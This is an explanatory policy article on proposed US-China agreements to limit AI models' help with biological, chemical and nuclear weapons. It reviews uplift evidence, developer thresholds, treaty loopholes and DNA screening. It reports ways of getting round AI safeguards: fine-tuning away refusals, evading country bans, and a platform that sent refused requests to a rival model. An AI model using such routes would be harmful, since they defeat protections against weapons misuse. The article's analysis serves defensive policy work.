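# International agreements to restrict biological, chemical and nuclear weapons capabilities in AI models

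## What would be restricted, and how much do AI models help with these weapons?

An international agreement to restrict weapons capabilities in AI models would commit rival states, chiefly the United States and China, to ensuring that models built under their jurisdiction cannot help anyone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Each state would do this on condition that the others do the same. No such agreement exists as of December 2026.

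These weapons are usually called CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The hard part of making one is obtaining the material, and AI models can do little to help with that, so the debate about AI is mostly about the other three. "Anyone" covers governments as well as non-state actors, meaning people or groups, such as terrorist organisations, that act for no government. A state weapons programme already employs specialists and needs different help from a graduate acting alone. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous the models are arises because people have different users in mind.

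### How a model comes to hold dangerous knowledge

The most relevant models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A developer starts with a network of simple calculating units and billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how the network responds to input. At first the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer's software feeds the network text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts each weight very slightly to make the correct word more probable. After trillions of words, the network can continue a passage from a chemistry textbook, but only because something that works like a knowledge of chemistry has formed in the weights. Engineers did not program this knowledge in, and they cannot delete it as they would a file, because what the network learned about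 toxins is stored in the same weights as what it learned about cooking.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can also change it. They would usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of text. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to train it to refuse certain requests, but others can use it to remove those refusals. So it matters a great deal whether a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, or publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

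Safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help that it is able to give. They include trained refusals, filters that block some questions and answers, and account monitoring. Capability removal makes the model unable to give that help. Anthropic's two top products, for example, are the same model with the capability left in. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Fable could give a virologist the same help as Mythos if its safeguards were off. To remove a capability, a developer would have to leave dangerous material out of the training text (data filtering) or alter the finished model so that it loses particular knowledge (unlearning). Researchers disagree about how well either works.

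This difference matters a lot for a treaty. A state can keep a promise of safeguards only if its companies run their filters properly for as long as the model is in use and nobody steals the weights. If the state instead promises removal, and the removal is thorough, the promise holds even after a theft because it concerns the model itself.

Both face the problem of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve legitimate and harmful ends. What helps one person make a pathogen more dangerous may also help another make the vaccine. Intent is also hard to judge from the outside, and sometimes from the inside. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Nathan Paxton's essay *Trump-Xi Summit* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September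 2026) makes the same point about states, arguing that watching someone use a biological tool tells an observer almost nothing about why they are using it.

Restrictions therefore also hinder scientists doing legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filter had been stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to block requests in dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter mostly blocked people with harmless purposes.

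Restrictions are meant to prevent uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve towards a weapon with an AI model than with the other sources available to them. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Uplift also depends on the person, since a beginner may gain most from patient explanation of the basics, while a specialist may gain nothing from that but a lot from having a month's reading done in an afternoon.

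### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons compared

Much of the biological knowledge needed for a weapon is public, because most of the relevant research is done for medicine. The materials are also relatively accessible, since ordinary laboratories use the same equipment and living agents reproduce, so an attacker can start with a small amount. Skill is therefore a large part of the remaining barrier, and an AI model acting as a tireless tutor might supply some of it. An AI restriction could plausibly achieve more here than in the other two domains because it might remove that tutoring, although the knowledge would stay public. It would also have greater drawbacks here than elsewhere, for the reason Constantin's figure illustrates.

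Chemical weapons are made from ingredients called precursors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1997, requires its members to declare and control the most important precursors, and international inspectors visit chemical plants. Chemical agents also do not multiply, so a large attack requires a large quantity, which is hard to buy or make without somebody noticing. An AI restriction would add to these existing controls and would be useful mainly against users who wanted help evading them.

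The barriers to building nuclear weapons are higher still. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, only states have ever built the plants that produce them, and inspectors track the stocks in most countries. Much of the design information is secret, so a model trained on public text should not contain it. Keeping nuclear weapons capabilities out of models would take rather little away from civilian users, but it would also do rather little to stop terrorists, who could not use the advice without the material. It might matter more for a government that had the material but lacked designers. A sufficiently able model might also work out from open physics some of what states have kept secret. Anthropic says its 5.2 models have solved two open problems in black hole physics, which makes this worry harder to dismiss, though that field is a long way from weapons engineering.

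Most of the published evidence on uplift concerns biology, where the question is most open.

### A trial with novices

The most direct evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

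All participants worked on the same five tasks, which together approximate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that gene therapists also use. Participants received goals but no protocols. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody explained the equipment, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The only training was in safety and, for both groups, four hours on how to use a language model. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

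Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the procedure, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is no sign of uplift. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a gap that chance alone would produce about six times in a hundred. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose only afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Given the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, and 2.62.

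People with AI also got further before they failed. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had made it through.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. The models often gave wrong answers when a task required exact DNA analysis, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice the errors. Over the weeks, the AI group lowered its estimate of how much the models helped, while the group without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped.

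Hong and colleagues do not conclude from these results that AI fails to help novices. They had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people finished in either group, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The result is reasonable evidence that those models did not have a very large effect for those participants, but it cannot exclude a moderate one.

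Those models are also old by now. The trial began with the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its own tests had put Opus 4 well below the level at which it could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biology, and that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. More users now know how to get good work out of a model, and tools built on top of the models do things that a participant in 2025 had to do by hand. Hong and colleagues say their figures do not estimate the worst that a frontier model could do.

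Some of the study's limitations have the opposite effect. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the procedure into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone making a real attempt would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole procedure without those simplifications.

### Anthropic's thresholds

A developer must judge how dangerous each model is before releasing it, and can hardly run an eight-week trial every time. Anthropic publishes its judgements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known weapons with catastrophic potential. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace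 the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a handful of world-leading specialists. Neither definition includes nuclear weapons.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it applies the matching protections as a precaution. It is more confident that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, because the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Mythos 5.1, and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold.

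The card for Mythos 5.1 describes those weaknesses in more detail. Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions that include images, where human experts average 0.22. It also passed the mark Anthropic regards as notable on two long tasks about planning how to acquire a pathogen. Anthropic then had specialists work through catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model trained not to refuse, and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, the rating for saving an expert meaningful time and filling gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave a 4, the rating for insight on the level of a world-leading expert. The reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors, figures that turned out to be guesses, and plans that stayed too optimistic until somebody objected. Users who knew how to object caught the errors and the others carried them forward,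 which fits what happened to the beginners in Boston.

The Mythos 5.1 card has less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. All its automated tests are biological, and its chemical evidence consists of expert ratings. Two of the chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. There are too few raters, and they disagree too widely, to conclude much about chemical uplift in either direction. Nuclear uplift is even harder to test in public, because an examiner needs to know the secret answers, and the governments that know them have good reason to keep both the questions and the results to themselves.

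Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026, and Anthropic again decided that the model did not cross CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work out a research plan with the model's help. One scenario was about viruses that infect bacteria and another was about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in time without the model. But no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes the model as very good at reviewing literature and doing computations but poor at telling which ideas are new and which details matter.

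Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this way of testing would warn of a sudden jump in advance. He also asks what number would have triggered the threshold. That seems a fair question, because when results rise with every release, that number needs to be set beforehand.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. In an earlier commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic narrowed the threshold from significantly helping threat actors to replacing world-leading specialists in particular, which makes it strictly harder to cross. Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older, broader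 wording, that last statement seems close to describing a model over the threshold.

The *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more of its tests with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments.

The CB-1 judgement is perhaps the more informative of the two for an agreement between states. The developer of some of the strongest models on the market does not rule out that, without safeguards, they would significantly help a science graduate towards making a known weapon. Its case that the remaining risk is low depends on filters, access controls and the security of the model weights.

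### What users have asked for

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes five cases of people using its models for biological work that could support weapons development. In all five, the users got around the company's ban on customers in certain countries.

The most elaborate case involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian and military institutions, disguised access to Claude. A filter had blocked a grant application for work meant to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more readily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found that the platform's developers had built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

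In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models limited the work to two of Anthropic's weakest, and the company judges that these gave limited help, mostly clerical work with data and some assistance with study design. In a third case, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how viruses of the smallpox family disable immune defences. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The remaining two cases concerned venoms and toxins with plausible medical uses. This work went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons of mass harm, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot separate good uses from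 bad in such fields, and that the only safe course is to reserve the strongest biological capabilities for vetted users.

It is easy to read too much into these cases. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Paxton notes that Google has reported one incident of its own, in which a user tried to compile a guide to developing a bioweapon. The companies can see users' conversations but not their laboratory work, so they can only estimate how much the models helped, and they are assessing their own products.

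The cases are better evidence that safeguards that differ between companies mostly change which model people ask. When one company's safeguards held, the users looked for a weaker model from the same company or a more permissive one from a rival. The obvious remedy is a common minimum standard for safeguards across countries, at least for models that people cannot download.

### Whether the laboratory is still the bottleneck

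Scientists have already used AI to design working viruses. The first, which a group at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in September 2025, infect bacteria, not people. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that such work is a reason to build layered defences now, before AI-enabled weapons are shown to be effective. Kaelber (2026), who researches AI-assisted bioengineering and how natural viruses jump between species, is calmer in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. Kaelber argues that any biodefence plan must account for AI-designed viruses now that laboratories have grown some, but that AI tools cannot yet invent a virus from nothing or let anyone manufacture one without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain.

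Sceptics go further. According to Kaelber, they argue that designing viruses is so hard that AI adds nothing to what the best humans can do, and that producing a weapon takes so much rare expertise that even a hostile state would struggle. Kaelber says those who dismiss the danger include the biologists Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who have both worked on synthetic viruses and on AI. Sceptics also argue that information was never scarce, and that an attacker still has to acquire the materials, make the agent, keep it stable and deliver it, none of which a chatbot does. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, takes the risk seriously but agrees that writing a protocol is different from being able to carry it out, and that AI has not yet removed the need for synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Paxton points out that biological weapons are slower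 and less predictable than other arms, so it is not obvious that a state would want them.

The Boston trial is the sceptics' best evidence. The organisers gave participants a stocked laboratory, so they didn't have to acquire supplies themselves, but about nineteen in twenty still failed, whether or not they used AI.

The reply is that the bottleneck is partly skill and labour, and AI reduces the need for both. Kaelber gives an example from protein design, which is similar to some of the work on viruses. In 2022 about one design in a thousand worked when somebody made it, so one person working for a year made no progress. By 2025 about half worked, and a small team could make real progress cheaply. The laboratory had not changed, but success took far fewer attempts. Kaelber expects the team size and money needed for a virus with new properties to keep falling.

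Panjabi names some observations that would show the barrier failing: a person without advanced training using AI to get past experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement, a dangerous AI-generated sequence appearing in an order to a DNA manufacturer, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. The trial tested for something close to the last of these and in mid-2025 found at most a modest effect.

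On this evidence, the sceptics seem right about novices using the models of 2025. Their argument is weakest for a team that already has a laboratory and trained staff. Such a team has largely solved acquisition and production but still needs the occasional piece of expertise or a few months of work, which is the kind of help Anthropic's testers say they got. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in June 2026 when it released Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Mythos. It judged the uplift limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and was less sure how much the model might speed up those who could.

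The states would also have to decide which AI to restrict. Kaelber argues that safeguards on frontier models would probably do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because the pivotal tools for designing biological molecules are specialised programs trained on biological sequences and structures, not chatbots. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum is concerned that an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by operating other software, could run such tools for a person who does not know how to use them. The combination may also have capabilities that testing either part alone would not reveal. An agreement that covered only chatbots would leave out the design tools, and one that tested chatbots and design tools separately could miss what an agent can do with those tools.

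## What would the states promise each other?

An agreement between two governments to keep weapons capabilities out of AI models could mean several different things. The weakest promise would be only that neither government uses AI to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They could go further and require companies to put safeguards on every model the public can use, or forbid the release of any model that gives too much help with such weapons in tests, whatever safeguards it has. The strongest promise would be that no model in either country has these capabilities, including models used only by the armed forces and intelligence services.

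| Promise | Who must comply | What counts as a breach | Threat it addresses | Cost to medicine and defence research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to develop the weapons | The government, with its laboratories and armed forces | Weapons work that uses AI | State programmes | Almost none |
| Safeguards on public models | Companies whose models the public can use | A state lets a company operate without the agreed safeguards | Non-state actors | Filters block some legitimate biology and chemistry; defence laboratories keep unfiltered models |
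| No release above a tested threshold | Every developer that wants to release a model | A model above the threshold reaches outside users | Non-state actors, and governments without strong models of their own | Scientists lose the strongest models or must apply for them |
| Removal from all models | Every developer, the armed forces and the intelligence services | Such a model exists anywhere in the country | Non-state actors and state programmes | Vaccine and biodefence researchers lose the capability too |

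### A promise about the government's own conduct

James Lewis (2026), of the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks an agreement on AI and biological weapons could take two forms. One is a political commitment by the United States, China and Russia not to do research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons. The other is a set of performance thresholds like those that govern missile exports. Lewis considers even the political commitment unlikely for now, because it would need the three presidents' personal support and they are busy with other things.

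The new pledge would also add little to the law. As Lewis notes, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already restricts the development of biological weapons, so a government that broke the pledge would usually be breaking the treaty as well. The United States and China both have nuclear arsenals, however, and neither is likely to keep AI out of its own weapons laboratories. For nuclear weapons, then, none of the four promises could realistically cover more than help to others.

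Some experts would use the existing treaties instead of the new pledge. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025 to discuss "red lines", meaning things AI should never do. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), several of them wanted courts to apply the existing weapons conventions to AI, because a newly negotiated treaty might be weaker. Lewis, too, would rather amend the existing agreements.

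This promise bans a purpose but not the tools, so it does not hinder medicine. For the same reason, a breach would be very hard for outsiders to detect, because the use of a biological tool reveals little about why someone is using it. The promise also does nothing to limit what terrorists can do.

### Safeguards on public models

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of the two delegations discuss something close to the safeguards promise. Kyle Chan proposes common guidelines for releasing models, including limits on what they may output about chemical and biological matters, to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious user looks for the least restrictive model in either country. In Anthropic's misuse cases, users moved to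 a rival's model when Claude refused, which suggests that people already switch models to avoid safeguards.

The Chinese contributors are broadly in favour. Qi Haotian lists guardrails for chemical and biological outputs among the first steps both countries could take in parallel, but doesn't want restrictions to hold back legitimate development or widen the gap with poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng argues that the aim should be to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors rather than to constrain each country's AI, which makes the subject easier to discuss than military or economic rivalry. Zheng also thinks an agreement between two countries would not be enough, because users would go to whichever country regulated least.

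Each government's promise has to be about effort: to require certain safeguards, test them and punish companies that leave them out. Someone will always get past a filter eventually, and if every such success counted as a breach, both states would be in breach most of the time and the agreement would mean nothing. The London experts discussed a much stricter wording, which would forbid AI systems from producing any response that could help malicious actors develop these weapons. Read literally, it would cover much ordinary chemistry teaching, and a single clever user could put a country in violation. The Future Society itself concedes, in a passage about infrastructure, that no guardrail can withstand every attempt to get around it.

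How much the filters hinder medicine depends on how the companies tune them, and the companies can change the tuning quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Defence research is unaffected, because the government can use versions without filters. This also means the promise does not restrain a state weapons programme.

### Thresholds for release

Lewis's second form is modelled on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which restricts the spread of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime is voluntary, dates from 1987 and has 35 partner countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), partners are supposed to apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these systems. China is not a partner but agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines.

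The MTCR limits what countries pass on to others but leaves them free to build missiles for themselves. Similarly, a release threshold for AI would let developers train a model that exceeded it and use that model internally, but not release it to the public. This is a large concession to the states, and is probably why a release threshold is easier to imagine than full removal.

Lewis nevertheless calls it premature, because nobody yet understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last. Lewis also warns that in past talks on conventional arms China always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons and excluded its own. Both sides would face the same temptation in negotiating over AI. A country whose best models were slightly behind would gain from a threshold set just above them, which would stop only its rival's releases. The leading country could propose a threshold that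 allowed its current products and stopped the other side from catching up with the next ones.

Missile controls also show that a threshold needs a rule for how to measure against it. A missile can fly further with a lighter payload, so a manufacturer can quote a payload and range below the threshold for a missile that could exceed it. The handbook chapter *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, therefore tells assessors to consider what the missile could do if its owner traded payload for range. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model with its refusals trained away and good tools attached, because a determined user would try to get it into that condition.

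Scientists have already drafted lines of this general kind. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". It had 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. To enforce this line, the signatories want governments to register models and training runs above certain sizes or capabilities. They would also make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

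The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 300 prominent figures have signed since September 2025, gives a slightly different prohibition as an example. It would ban the deployment of AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". The organisers leave the exact definition to scientists and diplomats. The call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments are about to miss.

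The two texts differ in ways that would matter in a treaty. The Beijing line applies to any AI system, released or not, so taken literally it amounts to full removal, while the Global Call's example applies only to deployment. The Beijing line's "design" leaves out help with production, which may be the harder part for biological weapons. The Global Call's "development" presumably includes it. The Beijing line also covers only substantial increases in ability, whereas "facilitate" has no minimum and could cover even the help a search engine gives.

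### A sample clause and its loopholes

A clause for the release threshold might read as follows:

> Each party shall ensure that no developer under its jurisdiction releases a model that tests have shown to substantially increase any person's ability to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon beyond what the other sources available to that person would allow.

It looks reasonably tight, but a party that wanted to get around it would have plenty to work with.

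A state could weaken the agreement by interpreting the word "model" narrowly. A developer could then release a chatbot and a biological design tool separately, each below the threshold, and let users connect them. It could also publish a small add-on file that restores what it had left out of the main product, and say that the file is not a model. The United States has reinterpreted the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in a similar way. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the State Department decided to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. Reuters expected the change to allow the sale of more than 100 large drones to Saudi Arabia. Five years earlier, Washington had moved some drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour into a less restricted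 category. The MTCR's limits of 500 kilograms of payload and 300 kilometres of range did not change in either case. Drafters of an AI agreement could write "system, including any tools it can operate" instead of "model", but that would also cover a lot of harmless scientific software.

"Release" is even more open to interpretation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model publicly, but would share it with selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. By July the group had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Washington could say that Anthropic had not released the model, and Beijing could object that 150 organisations were using it. China could make the same claim as Washington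 if a state company lent its strongest model to chosen institutes. Drafters could close this gap by counting any outside use as release, but that would also shut out the vaccine researchers who now get such models by applying for them. They would also have to decide whether a stolen model counts as released and, if so, whether the state that lost it is in breach.

States could also disagree about what "substantially increase" means. The Boston trial's estimate of the effect on novices ranged from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of their chances. A government that wanted to release a model could cite the low end of that range, and its rival could cite the high end. If the treaty set a number, such as a doubling, states would argue about the measurement instead, because even the Boston trial was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. Companies have trouble keeping such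 words fixed even in their own policies, as the dispute over Anthropic's CB-2 wording showed.

The closing comparison with "other sources available" may be the worst loophole, because once a model is on the market, it becomes one of those sources. Suppose each new model makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the one before it. No single release is a substantial increase, but after ten of them the novice is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start, and nobody has broken the agreement. A fixed baseline, such as what a person could have achieved without any AI, would close the loophole. But it would also block new models that added nothing to what people could already download, and developers would object, with some reason, that blocking those protects nobody.

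Even the wording "have shown" helps a government that does not look very hard, since a model that nobody has tested properly has not been shown to do anything. IDAIS would instead require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the line. That is the better rule, but it works only if such a demonstration is possible.

### Removal from every model, and the defence exemption

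All of these loopholes exist because a release threshold lets states keep the capability. Under a promise to remove the capability entirely, any model that had it would be a breach, whether or not it had been released, wherever it was and whoever used it. This is the only one of the four promises that would deny AI help to both terrorists and a party's own weapons programme.

States would also give up the most under this promise. People who design vaccines, detectors and antidotes need to know how the agents work, and some of them work for the armed forces. A state that removed the capability from all its models would lose help with its defences in return for a promise it could hardly check. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make other weapons easier to monitor. States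 can also misjudge a site they can see. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in error, after satellite images and soil samples had seemed to connect it to weapons production.

Governments would therefore ask for an exemption for defence research, and probably for intelligence work too. The London experts expected such resistance because they thought the strategic value of offensive weapons capabilities gave states a strong reason not to restrain themselves. They also predicted that governments and companies would invoke national security to escape rules on a related risk, losing control of AI.

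With a broad exemption, the strongest promise becomes something like a release threshold. It still hinders non-state actors but not state programmes, which are exempt. The exemption may also increase suspicion. Paxton, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes how a country's defensive measures can look threatening to a rival, whose leaders tend to assume the worst. An exempt military model that can provide detailed information about pathogens could easily be misread this way. The exempt models would also be the country's most dangerous ones to leak.

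A narrower exemption might help. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members make small quantities of the most dangerous agents for research into protection against them. Similarly, each party could declare a few exempt models, name the laboratories that use them and keep the models on isolated computers. But limiting the number of models would protect less than limiting the quantity of an agent. A small stock of nerve agent is enough for research but too little for a war, whereas one copy of a model can serve an entire weapons programme, and anyone with access can make another. A narrow exemption would lower the risk of theft and of misuse by insiders, but the other parties would still not know what the exempt laboratories were doing.

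### Restraint that neither side makes conditional

The promises described so far exchange one state's restraint for the other's. Several people who work on relations between the United States and China think this is the wrong model, at least for now. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the alternative "AI safety in parallel". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes an approach in which each country reduces the risks because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. The two countries talk so that each can learn from the other and see what the other is doing, and binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

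MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, take a similar view and cite a precedent. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already favored human control regardless of the other's policy, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. A broader understanding about human involvement in military AI followed in November 2026, though Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge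 of military AI*, 2026).

Governments could make some of the four promises in this way. Each could require safeguards at home, announce the requirement and describe the tests it uses. Sheehan suggests exchanging methods for detecting dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover new pathogens, as long as the exchange improves safety much more than it improves the models. The talks would not require trust, because when officials say they take a risk seriously, their counterparts can judge from the conversation how much thought they have given it, even though they cannot be sure that action will follow. Sheehan would also keep the talks separate from any deal that trades safety measures for access to American chips, since a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly.

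The attraction of parallel restraint is that a state can't cheat on a promise it made for its own reasons. But the Lima statement required little of either government, since neither, as far as anyone knows, had wanted to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. Zheng calls the statement largely symbolic but takes it as proof that the two can agree about unacceptable risks. Parallel restraint fits the safeguards promise fairly well, because both governments fear terrorists and the safeguards demand relatively little of them. It fits release thresholds less well, because keeping a profitable model off the market is expensive, and a government is less likely to do it alone if the other country's companies can then take the customers. It is very unlikely to get capabilities removed from military models, because a state would give them up only if it believed its rival was doing so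 too.

Others want more from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI and modest ones on America's. They also cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the two governments could define red lines in areas including biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander believe red lines might come eventually, after a period of building confidence. Sheehan admits that the parallel approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

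### Screening DNA orders instead

The two governments could also leave the models alone and agree to control a later, physical step, the purchase of DNA and RNA. Laboratories that need a particular stretch of either usually order it from a specialised company. With synthesis screening, the company compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Neither the United States nor China requires this screening.

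An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that the official talks between the United States and China should cover screening of DNA synthesis orders. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so customers could easily avoid rules that applied only in the United States. Firms with about 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily, and two of the biggest Chinese providers, BGI and GenScript, belong to the industry group whose members commit to screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening in the United States, and the Senate and the House are each considering a bipartisan bill. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative also jointly called for mandatory screening of both orders and customers in February 2026.

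Advocates say a promise to screen DNA orders is easier to verify, mainly because less depends on verification. ChinaTalk distinguishes contingent cooperation, in which a side that keeps its word loses out if the other cheats, from demonstrated cooperation, in which each side does something it already wants to do and shows evidence of it. A country that screens its DNA orders is safer even if its rival does not, and its AI companies lose nothing. The evidence can also be fairly concrete, since each government could report how many orders its companies screen or what share of companies have passed an outside inspection. Both measures are flawed, because companies dislike disclosing data about orders and a large number of tiny providers can distort the share. Journalists have already exposed suppliers that were willing to ship fragments of dangerous pathogens with very little scrutiny, a kind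 of outside check that is not possible for a military AI model.

Another advantage is that screening works whether the customer prepared the order with an American chatbot, a downloaded Chinese model, a specialised design tool or a textbook, so it avoids the earlier concern about agreements that cover only chatbots. Screening also does not slow medicine much, since ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years.

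But screening replaces only part of what an AI agreement would do. It does nothing about chemical or nuclear weapons, and a state programme can make its own DNA. Comparison with known pathogens should be least reliable for new designs that resemble none of them, and AI makes such designs more likely. ChinaTalk also points out that people can bypass the companies by using benchtop machines, or split an order among several providers, perhaps in different countries. For biological attacks by non-state actors, screening still looks like the better first agreement, because it requires less trust between the two governments than any limit on models would. Split orders would be harder to deal with, because the two governments might have to tell each other about suspicious customers, and ChinaTalk expects China in particular to be reluctant to do so.

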